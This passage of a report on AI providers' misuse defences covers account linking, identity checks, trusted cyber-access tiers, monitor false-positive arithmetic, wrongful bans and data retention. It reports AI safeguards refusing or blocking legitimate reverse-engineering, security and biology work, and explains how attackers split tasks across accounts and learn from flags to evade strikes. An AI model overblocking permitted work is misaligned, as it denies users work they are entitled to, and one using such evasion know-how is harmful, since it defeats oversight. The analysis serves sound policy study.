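| Every component, treating all accounts as one user | 0% | 22.3% |
| Every component, treating each account separately | 100% | 0% |
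| Every component, and who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

The monitor needed information about who received the answers, because even a perfect understanding of the requests did not resolve the trade-off between missing attacks and blocking innocent users.

These figures don't show what share of attacks real providers miss. The tasks were synthetic, the researchers constructed the innocent requests for the same components, and they had no public data on how often people combine answers from separate accounts. They also assumed that attackers could use as many free, unlinkable identities as they needed. A provider could make that assumption less realistic by linking accounts reliably or making identities expensive. It might also accept a false-block rate above 1% on a narrow and very dangerous subject. Sun and colleagues suggest other measures, such as limiting retries or restricting what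 users can do with the answers, and acknowledge that these can reduce access.

### Many users behind one account

The opposite problem arises when one account carries many people's traffic. In a chatbot company's account, one customer's misuse may be too small a share of the traffic to trigger a limit or a warning. A monitor that treats the whole account as one user may also combine questions from unrelated customers. A reseller's account may carry the traffic of many such companies.

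OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a code that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells developers to create it by hashing a username or email address, which converts it into a string of characters that doesn't directly reveal the original. If the user hasn't signed in, the developer can send a code for the session instead.

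Developers have a practical reason to use identifiers for individual users. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above certain thresholds, it may temporarily withdraw access to the models concerned from the developer's whole organisation. If the developer uses identifiers, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how developers can send these warnings to their own support or investigation staff.

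Resellers can pass the identifiers on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how to send them through its service to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter's *User tracking* says the company combines the developer's code for a user with its own hashed identity and sends the result to the model provider.

An identifier lets the provider tell one app's users apart, but it is only as reliable as the app's own accounts. If someone opens a second account with a different email address, the developer will normally produce a new identifier. A session identifier may last only for one visit. The same person can also have unrelated identifiers in different apps. The provider also has to trust the developer to assign identifiers honestly, which is a weakness if the developer is the attacker.

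### Identity verification

Identity verification, which banks call know-your-customer, ties an account to a real person or business. OpenAI introduced it in 2025 for access to some advanced models. At the time, one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can now verify only one account or organisation. Someone who loses a verified account should therefore be unable to verify another in the same name.

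OpenAI requires an original government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or residence permit, and may ask for a selfie. It doesn't accept scans or digital identity cards. Businesses may have to supply official records and a tax or registration number. OpenAI won't manually override a failed check or explain the decision in detail, although some users can retry or appeal.

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, for similar checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask users for identification when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. Users who repeatedly fail can ask Anthropic to review their case. The checks apply in only a "small number of cases", as Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports, so most users can still open an account without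 showing a document.

### Trusted access for security work

A provider can also use identity checks to relax its safeguards for people who need them relaxed. A penetration tester, who attacks a client's computer systems with permission, may ask a model for the same help a criminal would. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) explains that its programme is based on the idea that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards.

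OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added further levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

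| Programme tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work, such as malware analysis |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more powerful models, and access to specialised security models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real |
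| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, to test them |

OpenAI and Anthropic treat their most capable models differently. A Blue user gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless the user's organisation has Red access. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval, and its API accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier, and the tier determines what kinds of work they will help with. An approved individual can therefore use Mythos with reduced safeguards for defensive work, while OpenAI normally reserves the equivalent access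 to Astra for organisations.

For individual access, OpenAI requires a paid plan and a hardware security key in addition to a document. The key is a physical device that protects the account at sign-in, which makes it harder for someone else to take over an approved account. Members who do not meet the requirement return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

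For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks organisations to confirm that they use company-controlled devices, run background checks and limit outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also provide evidence of its security programme and its testers' experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

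Both companies also try to keep approved users from passing on their access. OpenAI prohibits ordinary Daybreak customers from offering the service to outside users, though a partner programme now lets some companies build the models into their products, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that uses its programme. It accepts services in which the firm's staff operate the model and give customers finished work, and some defensive products that customers cannot direct. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

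These programmes cover cybersecurity, where a legitimate tester can often name an employer, a client and a system they have permission to attack. OpenAI also has a special access programme for beneficial life sciences work.

### The case for and against identity checks

OpenAI argues that advanced models must be widely available for defenders to find and fix weaknesses faster. It acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry greater risks, and says it controls those risks through identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal commitments. Anthropic says more generally that knowing who its users are helps it prevent abuse and enforce its rules. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the consultancy Forrester expected OpenAI's checks to help it exclude malicious developers and tie each developer to one organisation.

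Trusted access is well justified because it lets a provider keep strict safeguards for everyone else without refusing all legitimate security work. It is less effective against people who open new standard accounts after a ban, since they may never face an identity check. Checking every user would address that problem more directly, but it would also burden hundreds of millions of people.

Some users would be unable to pass an identity check because they have no current photo document, or only a digital one. Nationality can also matter. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether people with Russian documents could verify, wherever they lived. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic says it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share access. It is also more cautious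 about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An organisation that has never misused a model can therefore fail to get access because of where it operates or whom it serves.

Small firms face a higher barrier than established ones. A penetration-testing company can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Someone who works alone can't apply for that tier as an individual.

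Checks also fail for people who appear to qualify. In another forum thread, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer reported being rejected after verification had appeared to succeed, with no chance to retry. That is one unverified complaint, but OpenAI has acknowledged a wider technical problem in its verification process. It corrected the problem, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

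Others object to losing their anonymity. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users feared companies would store their documents and use them for other purposes, which Anthropic denies. People may also be less willing to ask about their health or politics if the provider knows their legal name.

Identity checks do not stop everyone they are meant to stop, because a genuine-looking document and a matching face don't show what the person intends or who will use the account later. Some attackers will use stolen identities or pay other people for theirs. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having a red team try to get round the checks and having experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal to test. If a usable identity cost $500, an attacker who needed 17 accounts would spend about $8,500, which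 would discourage many individuals but few well-funded groups.

A provider may be able to get some of the benefit of identity checks without collecting names. For age checks, Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that the company receives only a pass or fail from an outside verifier, Yoti, which deletes the user's documents and selfie. A pass alone wouldn't show that a banned person had returned. To detect that, the provider would need a code from the verifier that was the same each time a person verified an account but didn't reveal who they were. Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials as a possible remedy for unlinkable accounts. Such a system would still exclude people without acceptable documents and be vulnerable to borrowed identities.

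## Wrongly flagged users

Identity checks exclude some people who have done nothing wrong, and monitoring affects many more. The number of users wrongly flagged depends on how accurate the monitor is and how rare attackers are.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of them attackers. Its monitor catches 80% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 80 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are attackers, is 80/1,080, or about 7%.

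More generally, if a share π of users are attackers, the monitor catches a share R of them, and its false-positive rate is F, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With 1,000 attackers among the million users, the same monitor would have a precision of 44%. With ten attackers, it would be below 1%.

The detectors tested in research look much better because attacks make up a large share of the test data. In a test where half the scenarios were attacks, about 95% of the flags raised by Magnet, which records the components a user has obtained, were correct. Its results imply that it flagged about 4% of the harmless scenarios. If one in 10,000 users were an attacker, then at the same rates Magnet would flag 75 of the 100 attackers among a million users, along with nearly 40,000 innocent users. Ordinary customers may set off Magnet much less often than the harmless test scenarios did, but the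 false-positive rate would have to fall more than 500-fold before half its flags were correct.

Mistakes also add up over time. If the monitor flags a different 0.1% of innocent users each month, it will flag about 1.2% of them in a year, or 12,000 out of a million.

A second check on flagged users can improve precision considerably. In each example below, it confirms 80% of the attackers the first monitor flagged.

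| Share of wrongly flagged users whom the second check also flags | Attackers still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 50% | 64 | 500 | 11% |
| 5% | 64 | 50 | 56% |
| 1% | 64 | 10 | 86% |

The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both are language models reading the same conversation, the same alarming words may mislead both, as in the 50% row. A reviewer who looks at other evidence, such as the account's history or the customer's explanation, is more likely to notice an error. The second check also clears 16 of the attackers, so the provider may want to keep watching those accounts.

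Without a second check, banning every flagged user would remove 12.5 innocent people for each attacker. The provider could justify that only if stopping one attacker prevented more harm than 12.5 wrongful bans cause. This might be true when the attacker is trying to make a pathogen, but it is hard to believe when the attacker wants to remove advertisements from a television. For most subjects, the first response should therefore do little harm and be easy to reverse, such as a delay or an answer from a less capable model. The provider can reserve bans for cases that a second check has confirmed.

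### Who gets flagged by mistake

People whose work involves dangerous subjects are the most exposed to wrongful flagging. OpenAI tested its models on advanced security requests, such as chaining several vulnerabilities into one attack. Its specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026). OpenAI intends the standard model to refuse most such requests, so an authorised tester with only standard access will get the same refusals as a criminal.

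Biologists have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 hands some questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic has a verification programme for life-science organisations whose legitimate work this disrupts. It accepted from the start that some questions would be wrongly flagged. When it released Fable 5, *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described the safeguards as "deliberately conservative".

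Novelists and content moderators can trigger flags because of what their characters say or what other people post. A thriller writer who pastes in a villain's plan and asks for the next scene could match SpecGuard's rule about a harmful objective followed by a request to continue. Moderators may submit hundreds of abusive posts for the model to sort. Anthropic's classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so they can flag a conversation for text the user never typed.

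The language of a conversation can also affect the error rate. On SafeDialBench, SpecGuard wrongly flagged harmless conversations nearly four times as often in English as in Chinese. Providers and researchers have less test data for less common languages than for these two, so a badly chosen threshold could go unnoticed for longer in those languages.

People who share an account can lose access because of what someone else did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (November 2026) lists shared team accounts among those that users said OpenAI had closed. Those reports are unverified, and some of the sharing may have broken OpenAI's rules. One subscriber said that OpenAI had banned them over a supposed link to a closed account, but denied ever having another account. IT之家's *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃* reports that OpenAI rejected this user's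 appeal after about an hour. If the user is telling the truth, the link was a false match, which is a risk of linking accounts.

### The reverse-engineering complaints

In October and November 2026, users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents complained that the companies were blocking them for reverse engineering, or analysing finished software to learn how it works. A new tool, Reverse Engineer Anything, had made this much easier. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that people used the tool with Codex and Claude Code to put new operating systems on smart TVs and revive gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned.

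The best-known complaint came from a security researcher known as log4j. The researcher reported that OpenAI disabled their account on 23 October, about two days after they began posting about gaining full control of their own Samsung TV. OpenAI's email gave the reason as "Cyber Abuse" and included an appeal button, but did not identify the activity. The researcher put the loss at about $500 and said they had used OpenAI's tools only for reverse engineering on their own machine, never to find or exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI has not confirmed what triggered the ban, and the connection with the TV is uncertain because CafeF notes that log4j's post about the ban did not mention it.

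Other users described similar experiences. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first report of a Codex ban to 12 October, when a user said they had lost a four-year-old account after trying the tool. On 2 November, a developer reported receiving a warning after asking Codex for a security review of their own code. These reports are also unverified.

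Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, responded on X on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. His post is good evidence that OpenAI's systems were making mistakes, but it does not show that any particular ban was a mistake. By 11 November OpenAI had not officially commented on the complaints, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026). It had also not said how many accounts it had restricted or whether it would restore them.

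Anthropic confirms in its documentation that its classifiers can interrupt this kind of work, and it lists searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities as one of the triggers. When the classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, Claude reruns it on the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user about the switch. In the documentation that KIberblick quotes, the switch is described as "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag".

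The consequences were therefore usually milder for Claude users. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware journalist, said that on 31 October Claude Code began blocking checks on software he was developing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) reports that he switched to Opus 4.8 and carried on. The article also mentions one user who allegedly lost their Claude account after using the reverse-engineering tool, then got it back.

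Some refusals during these weeks came instead from two sentences in Claude Code's instructions. Anthropic confirmed on 30 October that it had added them to discourage users from copying specific video games. IBTimes Australia's *Claude Code Game Clone Ban Sparks Backlash* separates these refusals from others that appear to come from the cybersecurity safeguards, such as one involving a developer's own anti-cheat code. Anthropic has not published refusal figures for the game rule.

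An overcautious cybersecurity filter explains the restrictions on reverse engineering in a way that fits the available evidence better than Koebler's view that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of their devices. Matt Brown, a penetration tester, said every block he had encountered matched the cyber category. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* also points out that there is no evidence that removing advertisements or tracking triggered the restrictions.

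Brown and log4j have both turned to models they can run themselves. IBTimes UK reports that Brown used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find undisclosed Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. The hardware is expensive, and log4j thought a setup like theirs made sense only for someone with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare. If false flags drive skilled users to open-weight models, the provider loses customers and can no longer monitor what they do. Malicious users could also switch to open-weight models.

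### What providers have measured

The best public figures concern Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first published version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The later production version flagged 0.05% of queries, and its false-positive rate was at most that, since some of the flags may have been correct. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest a large improvement.

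Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers appear to block legitimate requests more often than some of its other classifiers. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges customers for some requests that it refuses before the model produces any output. It applies this policy to the biology, distillation and frontier-model-development classifiers because they have the lowest false-positive rates. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, which implies that the rate there is higher, but it has published no figures for either group. Under this policy, a biologist may have to pay for a request that the classifier wrongly blocks.

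Bans are harder to assess. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, equal to about 0.4% of all the bans it imposed in that period. If people who did not appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million mistaken bans. The true figure is probably much closer to 42,000, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts. But some innocent people will not have appealed, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected appeals from others.

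When Anthropic tightened its controls on outside software that imitated Claude Code, its abuse filters automatically banned some users by mistake. An employee acknowledged the error and said the company was reversing the bans, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model, and affected users could regain full access by verifying their identity. Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that this would not suit everyone and announced a plan to judge individual requests in most cases, rather than restrict whole accounts. Under OpenAI's later guidance for GPT-5.6, extra checks can still depend on an account's recent activity. The autumn complaints suggest that the change was incomplete, or that bans followed a separate process.

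### Appeals and what users lose

OpenAI users can appeal through the link in its emails or an online form. Google's Gemini users follow the instructions in their notice, though some developer tools have separate forms. Claude users have to sign in with the banned account, if the system still allows it, to reach Anthropic's form. None of the three companies has published a uniform deadline for decisions, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. The site advises against opening a new account in the meantime, because this may break the rules and damage the appeal.

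Anthropic publishes totals for appeals and reversals. OpenAI has not released figures for the bans behind the autumn complaints, so the public has only conflicting individual stories. One user said that OpenAI rejected an appeal in less than an hour with a standard letter. Another said that repeated appeals got an account restored in about 20 minutes. Someone may have read an appeal that was rejected quickly, but the user has little reason to believe that anyone examined the case carefully.

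Even users who win an appeal may not learn what went wrong, and those who lose may not know how to avoid being flagged again. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer described building a tool to export account records from their own company's software. Codex wrote the code, and about a day later OpenAI sent a cyber-abuse warning. The developer appealed, and OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the message or the rule. The developer asked for the conversation, the section of the policy and a short explanation. In a later reply, someone who appeared to be OpenAI staff called the suggestion useful but gave no date for any change.

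Suspended ChatGPT customers have reported losing years of conversations, notes and diaries. Someone who uses a coding agent at work may also miss a deadline if their account is suspended. OpenAI keeps accounts suspended during an appeal. This is a reasonable precaution after a request for child sexual abuse material, but it would be hard to defend for a disputed security flag.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all let customers export their data while their accounts are active. A provider could reduce the damage from mistaken bans by keeping export available during an appeal, with the flagged material removed if necessary. This would let innocent customers recover their work without giving attackers any new answers.

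### A safe harbour for researchers

People who test safeguards for legitimate reasons are likely to trigger many correct flags. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of losing accounts or facing legal action discouraged such research. They proposed that AI companies offer good-faith safety researchers two protections. With a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for testing and disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, and independent reviewers such as universities would help decide who qualifies.

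Attackers could claim to be researchers to get protected accounts. Strikes would not limit these accounts, so an attacker who obtained one could keep trying until something worked. Advance registration and outside review would make the accounts harder for attackers to get. The company could also leave its classifiers on, since it can protect researchers from bans without making harmful answers easier to get.

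Companies have since created several forms of authorised access, including bounty programmes and the verification schemes for security professionals. These help the people they admit, but each company still chooses who may test its products and on what terms. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak before asking for permission has no general protection under Anthropic's usage policy.

Applicants can also have trouble finding out what authorised access includes. Anthropic says on its help page about model switching that Opus 5.5 is not available in the Cyber Verification Program, but its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* page lists the model in every tier. The second page reflects the programme's October changes, so the first is probably out of date.

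In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical protections to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. It concluded that the main obstacles to this research were the companies' terms and their control of accounts, which a copyright exemption would not change. Researchers therefore still depend largely on the companies to offer a technical safe harbour.

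### Whether explanations help attackers

A provider can object that telling users why it flagged them would also teach attackers what to avoid. Experiments by Sun and colleagues support this objection, since attackers succeeded far more often when they could learn from whether each request got through. But attackers already get that information whenever a model refuses or a classifier blocks a reply. Anthropic goes further by telling users when a request has caused a switch to another model.

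An attacker learns more from an explanation when a hidden monitor leads to a ban a day later. Suppose the attacker in the strike model, whose attempts succeed one time in ten, has two accounts, and the provider bans each at the third flag. The attacker then has about a 70% chance of at least one success across both accounts. If a detailed explanation of the first ban helps the attacker halve the share of failed attempts that are flagged on the second account, the chance rises to about 82%. If the provider can keep the attacker from opening a second account, the chance is 45% with or without the explanation.

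The objection is therefore strongest against revealing a monitor's exact rules or scores to anonymous users who can easily return. It is much weaker against telling users which section of the policy applied, since attackers can already read the policy. Identifying the flagged conversation reveals more, but an innocent user often needs that to answer the accusation. A provider could tell every flagged user which section applied, and identify the conversation once a human has reviewed the appeal or the user has verified their identity. The developer with the export tool could then have explained the code that caused the warning without learning how the monitor detected it.

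## Stored conversations, human review and reports to the police

A provider can show a user the conversation that led to a flag only if it has kept that conversation. Defences against persistent attackers differ in how much message text they need, from none to a long history. Staff may read anything the provider keeps, hackers may steal it, and the police may ask for it.

### What each defence needs to keep

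| Defence | What the provider has to keep | What the record could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | A credit balance and the time of the last request | How heavily someone uses the service |
| Strikes | The number and dates of flags | That the provider suspected misuse |
| Running risk score | One number | How alarming the messages looked to a classifier |
| Magnet's record of components | A one or zero for each component on a list | Which parts of a known attack the user has obtained |
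| Buffer of suspicious prompts | The text of up to 30 prompts | The user's most alarming questions |
| Search for related questions | The text of past questions | Most of what the user has asked |
| Human review, appeals and patches | The flagged conversation and its context | Everything the user and the model wrote |
| Account linking | Payment, device, network or identity data | Who the user is |

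The buffer holds little text, but a leak would expose the 30 worst-looking things a person had asked. Liao and colleagues designed a search for related questions that needs much more stored text. The provider can't know in advance which questions will matter, so it has to keep nearly all of them.

Stored risk scores reveal less about users than stored conversations do, but they are harder to check. If a provider keeps only a score of 0.9, a reviewer can't tell whether the user was planning a crime or writing a novel about one. An innocent user who appeals then has to rely on their own copy of the conversation.

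### How long providers keep conversations

For API customers, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Customers can apply for exemptions. One, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps their content out of these logs but leaves the rest of the platform unchanged, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. Under the stronger promise of zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't keep an eligible customer's prompts or answers after it has processed the request, according to the terms in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

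The table compares these API terms with the consumer terms, and with Anthropic's and Google's terms, as the companies published them in 2025.

| Provider | Ordinary consumer chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | API customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer where security or the law requires it | Up to 30 days, or none with zero data retention |
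| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Text for up to two years, safety scores for up to seven | Up to 30 days, or none by agreement, except safety results and material needed to combat misuse |
| Google | 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read | 55 days for abuse monitoring on the Gemini API; some cloud customers can opt out of prompt logging |

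A flag can therefore extend retention from weeks to years. This helps defend against slow attacks, but people flagged by mistake lose the most privacy. Under Anthropic's terms, a safety score could outlast the text behind it by five years, and during that time nobody could check whether the flag was right.

Thirty days of stored conversations would cover most of the 34-day effort estimated earlier for someone trying to break Anthropic's classifier at 100 prompts a day, but not all of a project lasting several months, unless an early message was flagged and the provider kept it.

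### What monitoring remains under zero data retention

A provider can still screen each request as it arrives and block the answer. An API request often includes the earlier turns of the conversation, because the customer's software sends them again each time. The provider can then check for gradual escalation within a session without keeping any of the text.

The provider can also keep request counts, billing records and, where its contract allows, classifier results. These are enough for rate limits, strikes and a running risk score. But the provider can't search old questions for the parts of a divided task, and its staff can't read a flagged conversation the next day. It also has fewer real jailbreaks to study when it writes a patch.

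OpenAI acknowledges that its existing monitors for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect such patterns without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. Anthropic had made the opposite choice two months earlier, with its 30-day retention requirement for Fable 5. OpenAI's approach would be better for hospitals and law firms if it detects attacks about as well, but the preview is not evidence that it does.

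### Designs that keep less

A provider can reduce what it stores by deleting most conversations quickly and keeping only those that are flagged. But a task divided into several questions may not be flagged until the last one, after the earlier ones have been deleted. Keeping a compact record such as Magnet's would preserve some of the evidence, but only for attacks that experts had listed.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes in which a model records facts from earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT uses them to answer more carefully, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in tests about harming others and by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting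 rates, so the practical gain is unclear.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score would matter more if OpenAI used the notes to punish people, because a mistaken note could remain after the conversation that disproved it was gone. For now the notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

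Aggregate analysis limits what staff see. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, looks for patterns across large numbers of conversations in four main steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts features such as the topic and what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
2. The system converts these descriptions into embeddings and clusters similar ones.
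3. A language model writes a title and summary for each cluster, again without personal details.
4. The system drops clusters that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

Analysts then browse the summaries instead of the conversations. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, but the accounts used prompts with a similar structure.

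Clio is good at finding campaigns because thousands of similar requests form a large cluster. It is much worse at finding one careful attacker, whose few unusual questions may be dropped in the fourth step. Even if they are kept, the summary describes the group rather than what each member did. To ban someone, the provider has to go back to individual accounts and conversations, so it must have kept them. Clio also processes the original text, so it does more to protect users from curious staff than to reduce what the company collects.

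### The law on monitoring and disclosure

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and for abuse monitoring the most likely one is "legitimate interests" in Article 6. The company has to identify a real interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people affected. Preventing fraud and attacks can count as a legitimate interest, but the GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. So keeping every conversation for years would be much harder to justify than keeping flagged ones for months.

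Article 9 gives extra protection to information about health, religion, sexuality or politics. For chats that contain such information, a legitimate interest isn't enough, and the provider also needs one of the article's specific grounds.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only where a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Losing a free chatbot account may not be significant enough, but losing a tool that someone's job depends on might be.

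A nominal human review may not satisfy Article 22. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. An AI provider could face the same objection if its reviewers approved every automatic ban within seconds.

The US Stored Communications Act allows, but does not oblige, a covered provider to disclose a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure. It is unsettled how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. US law does require providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first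 half of 2026.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether a private chat with a model counts as hosting.

Police can also ask for data. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the company received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the following six months. Its own reports to the police are now far more common than these requests.

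### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, five pupils and an education assistant. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a police referral. They banned the user for breaking the usage policy but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

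Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff disagreed about reporting the account. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. Edelson argues that the company should have reported the account. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province's lawsuit alleges that the reviewers judged the shooter a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that the company's leaders declined.

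The ban also failed, because the shooter had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the RCMP released the shooter's name. A police referral would not have required OpenAI to recognise the shooter again.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's newer rules would lead it to refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now. The company had relaxed its criteria because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so the shooting may not have prompted all of it. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

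OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the province's claim that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but depends on what the police could have done almost eight months before the attack. The conversations are not public, and OpenAI has refused to show them to the province, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

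### Arrests after providers' reports

In September 2026 a report from Anthropic led to an arrest. A Florida woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, Anthropic's monitoring detected the statements and passed them to a human review team because of their severity, and the team reported them. Prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September.

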